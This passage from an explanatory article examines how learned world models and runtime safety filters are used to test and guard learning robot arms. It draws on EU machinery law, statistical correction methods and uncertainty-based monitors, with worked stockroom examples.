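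Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with examples from automated driving. It should suit a stockroom, where a handful of quantities determine whether a jar falls. Writing down everything that matters in a family kitchen is much harder, which was Roy and colleagues' objection. Sharing one set of assumptions is also risky, because if the minimum friction in it is wrong, the design, the simulated tests and the monitor will all be wrong.

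### Safeguards that don't use the world model

Two safety layers can also fail together because they share a sensor. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a robot in which one model proposes an action and a separate safety layer checks it, both using the same camera. If a pallet hides a worker from the camera, the model proposes a dangerous movement and the safety layer approves it.

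Suppose two layers share a camera and each misses a person in 1% of approaches. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.01 of approaches, or one in 10,000. But if half of each layer's misses happen because something blocks the camera, both fail in at least 0.5% of approaches, or one in 200. The second layer still cuts the number of misses by about half, but the joint failure rate is about fifty times what it would be if the errors were independent.

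A latent safety filter is vulnerable to this problem because it works from the same camera images as the policy. If the team also used the filter's world model to test the policy before release, both the test and the filter could miss a flaw in the model. Those who favour qualifying the simulator first therefore want some protection that doesn't depend on the world model. Stanford Law School suggests extra sensors, cautious behaviour when something blocks the view, and physical limits on the workspace.

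The stockroom could fit a gripper whose motor can't squeeze with more than 12 newtons. The 14-newton candidate could not then exceed that limit, whatever its simulated tests had predicted. A padded tray under the crate would save some dropped jars, and a light curtain could stop the arm when a person reached in. Each device is simple enough for an engineer to test directly, and none needs retesting just because the policy has learned something new.

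NVIDIA, which sells computers for robots, offers a more elaborate version in its Halos safety platform. The main chip contains a separate safety processor with its own power, clock and connections, so it can keep working if the AI software crashes. But the safety processor doesn't help with the pallet if it receives the same obstructed picture. NVIDIA also supplies a design that adds fixed cameras around the workplace, which may see what the robot's camera can't. These details come from NVIDIA's own description of Halos, which includes no accident or failure rates.

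Simple safeguards become more important as a robot does more work. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day. Improving the policy reduces that number, and a force limit or a fence makes the remaining mistakes less harmful. These safeguards also make the robot less flexible, because a gripper limited to 12 newtons can't lift a heavy crate and a fenced arm can't hand anything to a colleague.

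### What European law requires

The main European law for robot arms, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), directly addresses machines that change through learning. Known as the Machinery Regulation, it applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. In their risk assessments, manufacturers must cover hazards they can foresee, at the time of sale, from a machine's intended "self-evolving behaviour".

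The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A learning machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must keep data on its safety software's decisions for a year, and a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Nothing the machine holds may fall or fly out, a requirement that applies directly to the stockroom.

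The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. When such a system is built into a larger machine, only that system needs this assessment. A safety filter that keeps learning in service would probably need it, while a fixed force limiter would not fall into this category. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to let the policy learn and keep the safety functions conventional.

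If a change after sale counts as a "substantial modification", the person responsible for it takes on a manufacturer's duties. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Planned retraining falls outside this definition. The new gripper pads may also fall outside it, because the remedy is a firmer grip rather than a new guard, even though the pads make every earlier test of the arm unreliable. Engineers therefore need to retest after some changes that don't meet the legal definition.

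Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains the Act's closest provision to continuous validation. It requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after sale, however, changes that the provider set in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The stockroom's supplier might declare that it will retrain the policy every week, keep the squeeze below 12 newtons, and release only candidates that pass a specified gate. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and the stockroom's logs of mismatches would help with this.

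For machinery, the route to these duties has changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case (2026). It takes machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of provisions to carry over, which includes Article 72 on monitoring but not Article 43. The Machinery Regulation's exclusion of planned changes may have a similar effect to Article 43, but a supplier can't assume that a change plan written for the AI Act will be enough.

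The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and systems meant only to improve performance or convenience don't qualify. A world model inside a runtime safety filter seems to meet this test. The same model may not meet it if the developer only uses it in the laboratory to compare policies, even though its errors could lead the developer to deploy a dangerous policy on the robot.

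### Whether the rules accept evidence from learned simulators

Neither EU regulation forbids manufacturers from submitting a learned simulator's results or lists those results as sufficient evidence. Manufacturers usually look to technical standards for that kind of detail. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, concentrates on conventional protections, such as stopping functions and limits on speed and force. It appears to contain no procedure for qualifying a world model.

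Two newer standards projects are more relevant. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers functional safety and AI, and ISO 25785-1 covers robots that must actively balance, such as humanoids. NVIDIA, which leads work on the first and contributes to the second, describes TS 22440 as "emerging". A manufacturer would be unwise to assume that either one permits the use of a learned simulator before seeing the final wording.

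Oefinger and colleagues found the same gap in driving, where standards for simulation are most mature. They report that a 2024 white paper from an IEEE working group on autonomous driving lists world models as an emerging technology but sets no criteria for accepting their verdicts. An assessor who receives 10,000 simulated lifts from the stockroom's supplier therefore has no agreed way to decide how much they count, and a careful assessor will probably ask for real lifts as well.

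## Do simulated verdicts match what real robots do?

A learned simulator can rank robot policies correctly while showing the wrong outcome in many individual runs. Several such simulators, including those built on Veo and Runway's model, have put policies in nearly the same order as tests on real robots did, which is good evidence for simulated testing. Critics reply that these simulators get the physics wrong at the moment of contact, which is when an arm drops a jar or crushes it.

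### Ranking policies, predicting a rate and finding a hazard

Suppose a policy does something unsafe in a share $p$ of its real runs. The simulator shows the unsafe event in a share $s$ of those runs, and raises a false alarm in a share $a$ of the safe ones. The unsafe rate it reports is

$$q = sp + a(1-p) = a + (s-a)\,p$$

In this invented example, the true unsafe rate is 2%, the simulator shows 60% of unsafe events, and it raises false alarms in 1% of safe runs. Over 10,000 runs, the results would be:

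| | Simulator shows an unsafe event | Simulator shows a safe run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in reality | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Safe in reality | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 218 | 9,782 | 10,000 |

The simulator's estimated unsafe rate of 2.18% is close to the true rate only because its false alarms happen to offset the hazards it misses. It misses 40% of hazards, and 45% of its alarms are false.

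This chance agreement disappears when the policy changes. If retraining cuts the true unsafe rate to 0.1%, the same simulator gives 1.06%, more than ten times too high, and only 6 of every 106 alarms are real. If the true rate rises to 10%, the simulator gives 6.9%. Checking the simulator's total against one policy would not reveal either error.

Ranking policies is much easier. As long as $s$ and $a$ are the same for every policy and $s$ is larger than $a$, the reported rate rises with the true rate, so enough simulated runs will rank the policies correctly. A simulator that showed only 10% of unsafe events could still rank policies correctly, but it would be useless for finding hazards, which requires a high $s$.

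A simulator can rank policies in the wrong order when its errors differ between them. Suppose policy A drops the jar in 20% of its lifts, and the simulator shows every drop. Policy B fails in 30% of its lifts. In two thirds of those failures, the gripper closes a few millimetres short, but the simulator shows it holding the jar. The simulator therefore reports failure rates of 20% for A and 10% for B, and ranks B first even though B fails more often.

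A simulator can rank two policies in the wrong order even when one is much better. OpenVLA did far better than Octo in the real trials of the *WorldGym* tasks. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reports that some world models ranked Octo above OpenVLA when they used only two noise-removal steps per prediction, which saves time. The latent states of these models had learned only to reconstruct images. Models that had also learned how latent states change over time kept the right order. Developers who speed up a simulator therefore need to check its rankings again.

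### Replaying real actions in seven world models

To test individual verdicts, engineers can give a simulator the actions from a real run and compare the two outcomes. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with seven world models in *WorldOracle*. The team, which includes researchers from the robot maker AgiBot and from NVIDIA, assembled almost ten hours of footage in 335 recordings of human hands and two types of two-armed robot, the AgiBot G2 and the YAM. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water, and opening and closing drawers.

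In most of the recordings, a person controls the robot or does the task by hand. These recordings last about two minutes each and contain a series of attempts, roughly 40% of which fail. In the other 60 recordings, a learned policy controls an AgiBot G2, with the hesitations and corrections typical of policies.

Each world model receives the real starting image and the exact sequence of actions, then generates a video of what should follow. The actions don't change in response to the video, so a wrong outcome can't be caused by different actions from the policy.

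Duan and colleagues give each video three scores from 0 to 100 and average them for an overall score. For the outcome score, a vision-language model checks whether the objects at the end of each attempt are where they ended up in reality. The position score measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths, and the third score compares their appearance with the real recording. When 119 people compared pairs of videos with the real recordings, their preferences agreed with the scores about nine times in ten.

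All the models followed the arm or hand better than the objects it handled. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 had a position score of 89.4 for the arm but 45.4 for the objects. Another model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. The arm's path follows fairly directly from the commands, but an object's path depends on whether and how the gripper touches it.

In one run, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the model showed it picking the fruit up. In another, the predicted arm and objects stayed close to their real paths, with a position score of 80.8. But the video showed a drawer still open that the robot had closed, and the outcome score was zero.

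The models also got worse over time. The table gives results for the AgiBot G2 under human control:

| World model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full run | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 55.64 | 42.06 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 51.15 | 38.31 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 53.32 | 37.97 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 53.12 | 33.43 |
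| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 72.54 | 60.26 |

Cosmos 3 has the second-best overall score in the first 30 seconds and the worst over the full run. If the model wrongly shows a grasp succeeding in the tenth second, the fruit is in the wrong place for every later attempt. A short test could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong simulator for a long task.

GE-Sim 2.0 did best, but it had an advantage because its developers had pretrained it on the AgiBot G1, which resembles the G2. On the YAM, its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. Even on the G2, it followed the arm almost perfectly from all three cameras over the full run (96.96) but scored only 60.26 for outcomes.

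The outcome score also counts objects the robot never touched, so a model that left the whole scene unchanged would earn some points. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean the model got 60% of the attempts right. Safety engineers would rather know how many failures the model shows as successes and how many successes it shows as failures, but the main scores don't separate these two errors.

Replaying fixed actions also leaves out the policy's reaction. After a missed grasp on a real robot, the policy can detect the empty gripper and try again. But if the simulator wrongly shows the fruit in the gripper, the policy continues to the basket. The test then doesn't detect the failed grasp or show whether the policy could have recovered.

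### Why a missed grasp becomes a success

*World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) attributes these invented grasps to training data made up mostly of successful demonstrations. People recording demonstrations try to do the task correctly, so a world model trained on them has few examples of a gripper closing near an object and coming away empty.

The bias arises because camera images often don't settle what happened. A finger can hide the gap between the gripper and the fruit, and the model then has to rely partly on what usually followed similar images. Suppose that one such view is ten times as likely before a miss as before a successful grasp. If 2% of the grasps in the training data were misses, then by Bayes' rule

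$$P(\text{miss}\mid\text{view}) = \frac{10\times 0.02}{10\times 0.02 + 0.98} \approx 17\%$$

A model that had learned its training data perfectly would show a successful grasp about five times in six. But if the robot under test misses 40% of the time, the true probability of a miss after the same view is 87%, so the model's verdict would usually be wrong even though it had learned the physics as well as the images allow.

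Failures in the training data reduce this error. With 20% misses, the same calculation gives 71%. Duan and colleagues included failed or imperfect attempts, about 20% of the total, in their AgiBot training data so that models would learn the real consequences of bad actions. The explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it because they did not compare models trained with and without the failures. The outcome scores in the table come from models trained on this data, so adding failures doesn't solve the whole problem.

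This bias could grow as a robot keeps learning and its policy improves. A better policy drops fewer jars, so its recent logs contain fewer failures. A world model fine-tuned only on those logs would predict that jars almost never fall. Engineers can avoid this by keeping old failures in the training data and recording new ones on purpose.

Developers still have to measure the direction of each simulator's bias, because some, such as the Veo simulator, have produced success rates that were too low.

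### What made a world model a better evaluator

*GigaWorld-1*, by researchers at GigaAI and Tsinghua University, examines which features of a world model improve its verdicts. The researchers built a benchmark, WMBench, from 2,989 real recordings of eight tasks. People controlled the robot in about half of the recordings, and policies that sometimes failed controlled it in the rest. WMBench's main test runs policies in a closed loop, as the Veo system does.

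People compared each generated run with the real one and scored it from 0 to 3. Runs with the same outcome as the real one got 2 or 3 and the rest got 0 or 1, with the higher score in each case for realistic motion and objects. The study's 324,000 simulated rollouts came from more than 100 teams in a competition. Each rollout is a short segment, and a complete run consists of 20 to 30 of them, so people scored roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete runs.

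Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with these marks. That is higher than the comparison of Vista and Epona might suggest, since Vista made the more realistic driving videos but followed commands less well. The correlation is high partly because realistic video itself earns higher marks. The competition entries probably also varied a lot in quality, and almost any sensible measure can separate a good model from a very bad one. A high correlation is therefore compatible with Hou and colleagues' view that visual realism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful robot world model.

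Some visual measures were misleading, though. Background stability correlated at −0.45 with the marks, and surface texture stability at −0.42. A video in which nothing moves scores well on both, even though it shows none of the robot's actions. An AI judge's ratings of contact, force and friction correlated at −0.11, so they were no help in assessing these interactions, which matter most for safety.

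Good images at the start didn't guarantee good images later. Of five models without the researchers' added memory, Stable Video Diffusion had the most realistic frames in the first 8 seconds and the least realistic after that, by a standard measure that compares generated frames with real ones.

How accurately the generated arm followed its real path depended heavily on how the model received the robot's actions. The researchers compared four versions of one video model, scoring this accuracy from 0 to 1. The version that received no actions scored 0.16. Feeding in the actions as a separate stream of numbers left the score at 0.16, while adding them through a network that preserves their position in the image raised it to 0.26. The best version, which scored 0.35, received a map of where the gripper would be in each frame, aligned with the video's pixels.

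GE-Sim 2.0 also uses maps of this kind, and it had the best position scores on both robots in the replay test. However, the score of 0.35 is the same as that of the smaller finished GigaWorld-1 model, which also has a memory and more varied training data. The gains attributed to the map in this comparison may therefore have come from other improvements.

Giving the model memory improved its video over longer rollouts. The researchers had it keep the first frame permanently, along with summaries of the recent and more distant past. This reduced the Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) from 320.5 to 98.3 in the last 8 seconds of a 40-second rollout. The number of parameters mattered less, and a 5-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on the researchers' video measures than one with 22 billion.

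The researchers also recommend adding general videos of physical events to the robot recordings, but their evidence for this is weak. The videos raised the average of seven scores mainly by improving the stability of surface textures, one of the measures that correlated negatively with people's marks. Adding the videos slightly lowered the average of the other six scores, from 0.619 to 0.612.

Most of these comparisons assess video rather than verdicts. GigaWorld-1's headline improvement of 14.9% is also a video result, measured against one competing model on the average of six measures. A more relevant test compared real and simulated success rates on four tasks. The other models often overestimated success, while GigaWorld-1's rates were closer to the real ones. The researchers say that future work still needs to reduce this overestimation where failures involve contact.

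They also trained a vision-language model to mark the videos. It gave the same mark as people on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and came within one mark on 99.2%. A one-mark difference can still change the verdict, because a 2 means a correct outcome and a 1 means an incorrect one.

A simulator that does well on one benchmark may do badly elsewhere. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often video models hallucinate in robot scenes and found that the best model on one dataset was the worst on another.

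### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Even a biased simulator can be useful if engineers measure its average error and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for doing this. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robot arms.

The engineers choose $n$ scenes and run the policy in each of them twice, once on the real robot and once in the simulator. They then run the policy in $N$ further scenes in the simulator alone. If $Y_i$ is a real result and $\hat Y_i$ the simulated result for the same scene, the corrected estimate is

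$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}\hat Y_j}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-\hat Y_i\big)}_{\text{correction}}$$

Suppose the stockroom arm succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated lifts. In 100 further lifts tested both ways, it succeeds 88 times in simulation and 80 times in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 8 percentage points, and subtracting this from 90% gives a corrected rate of 82%.

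The method also gives a confidence interval, which contains the true value at the chosen rate even if the simulator is poor. This guarantee requires every scene to be an independent random draw from the conditions the engineers care about, and every result to lie within known limits. The engineers must choose the scenes for real trials at random, because a correction measured on easy lifts would be wrong for hard ones.

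A poor simulator makes the method less useful, since the uncertainty of the estimate depends on how consistently the simulator errs:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-\hat Y)}{n}$$

More simulated runs shrink only the first term. Even with unlimited simulation, the method improves on real trials alone only if $Y-\hat Y$ varies less than $Y$. It is easy to correct a simulator that is always 8 points too optimistic, but hard to correct one whose errors are unpredictable, even if they average to zero.

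Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a physics simulator and a Franka arm that picked up about 120 objects, many of them toy kitchen items. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 simulated ones, a slightly more efficient version of the estimator narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for the same precision.

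For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20%. When that policy started only from easier positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved nothing.

The extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, so the experiment only approximately met the assumption of random draws. Badithela and colleagues leave tests with learned world models to future work.

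The savings can be smaller for rare hazards. In the example with a 2% unsafe rate, the simulator misses a hazard in 0.8% of all runs and raises a false alarm in 0.98%. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but both add to the variance of $Y-\hat Y$. That variance is 0.0178, compared with 0.0196 for the real results alone, so even unlimited simulation would save only about 9% of the real trials. Roughly halving the weight of the simulated results would raise the saving to about a third, but engineers would first have to estimate the right weight.

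### Hazards that the real trials never contain

If the engineers removed all of that simulator's false alarms, it would still show 60% of unsafe events, so its estimated unsafe rate would be 1.2%. The simulator would be better, but its estimate would be further from the true 2% because false alarms would no longer offset the missed hazards.

The correction should add the missing 0.8 points. But if the engineers test 60 lifts both ways, there is a 62% chance that none of them contains a hazard the simulator misses. The correction is then zero, and the estimate stays at about 1.2%. If one of the 60 does contain such a hazard, the estimate rises to about 2.9%. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but the engineers have only one set of trials. A valid confidence interval has to allow for this variation, so it would be far too wide to confirm that the robot drops no more than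 one jar per thousand lifts.

Some hazards are too dangerous to stage in real trials. Engineers won't put a person's hand under a moving gripper, so the paired trials measure the simulator's errors only when no hand is present. If the simulator wrongly shows the arm stopping short of a hand, the correction can't account for that error, however many ordinary lifts the engineers record. A dummy hand could help if the policy reacts to it as it would to a real one.

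Engineers can also stage rare but harmless failures, such as lifting wet jars over a padded tray. Simply adding these lifts to the random sample would give wet jars too much weight. Engineers can instead report a separate rate for wet jars or, if they know how often jars are wet in normal use, weight the results to match.

The correction also applies to only one policy in one simulator. A policy update might replace obvious fumbles with near misses that the simulator shows as successes, and the old correction would then be too small. For the policy already in service, stockroom staff can collect new pairs without extra trials by simulating lifts from logged starting images and comparing the results with what happened. A candidate policy has no such logs, so it needs paired trials on the real arm.

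## Can a robot tell when its world model is wrong?

Paired trials show how far off a simulator is on average, but they take time to collect. An arm that has just gripped a jar needs to detect within a fraction of a second whether its world model is wrong about that jar. It can't look up the true state of the world, so it has to rely on a signal computed from its own sensors and models. Researchers disagree about which signal to use, and one of the main candidates can indicate an error at the same moment that another indicates none.

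### A quadcopter and a fan

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, had a quadcopter learn to follow a rising and falling path while a safety controller kept it off the floor and ceiling. They wrote the physics by hand and added one unknown term:

$$\dot v = k u + g + k_0 + d(x)$$

Here $v$ is the vertical speed, $u$ is the thrust command, $g$ is gravity, and $k$ and $k_0$ are constants that the team measured on the ground with a scale. The term $d(x)$ covers everything the other terms leave out, and it can vary with $x$, the vehicle's height and speed. The vehicle measures $d(x)$ in flight by subtracting the acceleration that the other terms predict from the acceleration it observes.

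A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates an unknown function together with its uncertainty. Here, it uses these measurements to estimate a likely range for $d$ at each height and speed. The safety controller then computes which states it can keep safe even if $d$ takes the worst value in its range.

That calculation took about two seconds, so between updates the vehicle only checks whether the range is still likely enough to contain $d$, given new measurements. Suppose the range runs from −1.96 to 1.96 metres per second squared and originally had a 95% chance of containing $d$. New measurements put $d$ at about 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which reduces the chance to 82%. If the engineers require at least 90%, the safety controller takes over, even if the vehicle is still far from the floor.

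In one test, the team switched on a fan whose airflow was strongest near the ground. The quadcopter hit the ground several times when it flew without the check. When the check was running, the safety controller took over as the quadcopter met the airflow, and the quadcopter avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight.

Another flight is closer to the case of a robot that keeps learning. The quadcopter began with a cautious safety model and after 10 seconds replaced it with one learned from its own data. The new model was worse because it was based on so few measurements that it was too optimistic. The check kept the vehicle safe by repeatedly overriding the learning controller near the ground until a third model, based on 20 seconds of data, corrected the mistake.

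This method is hard to transfer to a robot arm that works from camera images. The quadcopter's model had two state variables, which a motion-capture system measured, and the calculations become impractical as the number of variables grows. A latent safety filter, which uses a world model to predict and block dangerous actions, has no equation to check and may work with hundreds of variables. The version that Fisac and colleagues flew also gives only a local guarantee that the safety controller will probably maintain or raise the computed safety level at the current moment.

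### Disagreement among several predictors

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses disagreement between neural networks as a sign that the world model may be wrong. Its system, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of networks to the world model, each of which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the proposed action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random values. They tend to agree where the recordings are plentiful and differ where they are scarce.

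A prediction can also be uncertain because the outcome is partly random, so UNISafe separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If predictor $k$ outputs the probability distribution $p_k$, the disagreement among $K$ predictors is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is a version of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions combined, and the second is the average spread of each one. Suppose two predictors estimate the chance that a jar will slip:

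| Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Disagreement $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the second row, the predictors all give the outcome 50/50 odds, so more data of the same kind would not help. In the third row, they all predict that the jar is secure, and the score is zero even if the jar then slips.

UNISafe uses conformal prediction on complete recorded runs to set a threshold for $u$. When it trains the safety filter, it treats any prediction with $u$ above the threshold as a failure, just like a toppled block. The filter therefore learns to avoid unpredictable actions several steps ahead.

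The filter works well only if its threshold is about right. Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated car whose training data contained no failures. It recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% when they raised the threshold by 0.3.

They also tested UNISafe on the simulated task of pulling a block from between two others, with 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
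|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Basic latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the basic filter and completed more tasks. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures, but it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. In a hardware test, the team replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked over a Jenga tower, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the basic filter.

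### When all the predictors make the same mistake

The stockroom's new gripper pads could produce the case in the third row of the table of predictors. Every network in the ensemble learned from lifts with the old pads, and the new pads look the same, so all the networks predict a secure grip. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations. They also assume that no unknown disturbances appear during operation, which excludes the stockroom's problem.

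Disagreement can also drop during a long prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent world model used in the Dreamer algorithms and UNISafe. On four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and running, they chose starting states where five predictors disagreed strongly. They had the world model predict 50 steps, then ran the same actions in the physics simulator. The disagreement soon fell to the level of familiar situations, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing.

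Their explanation is that imagined rollouts drift towards latent states that were common in training. For example, if a model trained mostly on good lifts starts a rollout from a half-slipped jar, the rollout may show a normal lift a few steps later, and the predictors all make similar predictions for normal lifts. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulated robots received, perhaps because the task was often going well in the common states.

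Berger and colleagues illustrate the drift with two-dimensional plots and treat it as an observation that needs further study. The measured gap between error and disagreement is stronger evidence. Berger and colleagues still consider disagreement informative about a single step, which helps UNISafe. Its safety value depends on the worst moment of a rollout, so one flagged step makes the whole rollout count as a failure. But if disagreement is below the threshold at the step where the rollout enters unfamiliar states, the later steps may look normal too.

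### Adjusting the margin after each error

A robot can also wait for the next observation and use it to correct its safety margin. Ordinary conformal prediction sets an error margin once and assumes that new data will resemble the old. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the margin after every step instead:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

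Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 if it didn't (a hit). The margin is set to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors.

Suppose the target miss rate is 0.2, the step size is 0.05 and $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ to $0.2 + 0.05(0.2-1) = 0.16$, so the margin expands to cover 84% of past errors. A hit instead raises it to $0.2 + 0.05(0.2) = 0.21$, so the margin shrinks to cover 79%. One miss cancels out four hits, so over time the method misses about one step in five.

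This long-run rate holds no matter how the data change. If the misses continue, $\alpha_t$ falls to zero and the margin becomes infinite, so the next error can't exceed it. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility. A fixed margin failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive margin's miss rate stayed close to its target.

The margin can be far too small at regular intervals even when the average miss rate is correct. Suppose the arm has stored 10,000 small errors when the pads change, and every error after that is large. Five misses take $\alpha_t$ from 0.2 to 0, and the margin becomes infinite. The next step is a hit, which raises $\alpha_t$ to 0.01. The margin then covers 99% of the stored errors, nearly all of which are small, so the next large error is a miss. The margin is infinite for the following four steps, and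 the cycle repeats. The miss rate is one in five, as guaranteed, but at 15 steps a second the margin is far too small three times a second. Storing only recent errors reduces this problem, because large errors soon make up most of the record.

### Checking the safety value against its own target

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this update to the safety filter's own estimates. Its method, ACoFi, compares the safety value the filter gave an action with a revised value it calculates after the next observation. The revised value has the same form as the target used to train the filter.

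ACoFi compares each safety value its filter assigns with the revised value one step later. If the filter gives a lift a value of 2.0 and then revises it to 1.4, the error is 0.6. If the revised value is higher, the error counts as zero, because only overestimates of safety are dangerous. ACoFi uses the recent errors to set a margin, and blocks actions whose safety value doesn't exceed the usual threshold by that margin.

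In one simulation, a car drove to a series of goals among obstacles. It spent an average of 140 out of 1,000 steps in states with a negative safety value with a fixed-threshold filter, and 36 with ACoFi at a target miss rate of 0.2. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to about 1.2.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem because the same learned safety function is used to filter actions and to count violations. If it wrongly rates a dangerous state as safe, the filter allows the action and the test doesn't count a violation. The guarantee has the same weakness: in the long run, at most the target share of the task policy's actions lead to a safety value below the threshold, but that value may be wrong. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and they don't claim that the rescue policy is safe.

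### Measuring the world model's error directly

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) proposes a more direct signal, the difference between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new camera images. Simple error monitors also use prediction error, but they stop the robot when the error is too large. This method instead uses the error to adjust how conservatively the filter evaluates the next action.

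At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It measures the distance between the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ and the inferred one $z_t$, which gives the error $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert$.
2. It adds the error to a record and uses adaptive conformal inference to set a radius, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It predicts the latent state that the policy's next action would lead to.
4. It searches all the latent states within the radius of that prediction for the lowest safety value.
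5. If the lowest value is at or below the threshold, the rescue policy takes over.

Suppose a world model predicts that lifting a jar leads to a state with a safety value of 0.9, and the value falls by 0.4 for each unit of distance from that state in the worst direction. Within a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.7, so a filter with a threshold of 0.15 allows the lift. If the jar starts to slide and the radius grows to 2, the lowest value is 0.1 and the filter blocks the lift.

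The same radius would matter less if the gripper were empty, because no nearby state would involve a dropped jar. Accounting for this difference is an advantage over a simple error monitor, which can stop an arm for a large but harmless error.

The maximum radius keeps the search close to states that the world model can represent sensibly. Cao and Bansal set it with conformal prediction on complete recorded runs. Each run starts with the maximum radius because the filter has no recent errors to use yet, and the radius can shrink if the predictions are accurate.

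### A bound on errors, not accidents

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the true error falls outside the radius. Over $T$ steps, the share of such errors is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is the share of steps in a recorded run that may exceed the maximum radius. Their simulated arm used $\alpha = 0.2$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. For a run of 200 steps, the last term is $0.85/10 = 0.085$, so the bound is 0.385, and it holds with 95% confidence. In other words, the error could fall outside the radius in as many as 77 of the 200 steps.

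The experiment on the real arm used looser settings. For 200 steps, the same formula gives a bound of 0.535 with only 75% confidence, so more than half of the errors could fall outside the radius.

Neither figure is an accident rate, so the stockroom couldn't use this theorem to show that the arm drops fewer than one jar in a thousand. Most errors outside the radius may be harmless, but one at the wrong moment could make the arm drop a jar. Even when the error is inside the radius, the arm could drop a jar if the safety value is wrong or the rescue policy fails.

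### A slippery road, a vase and a tomato

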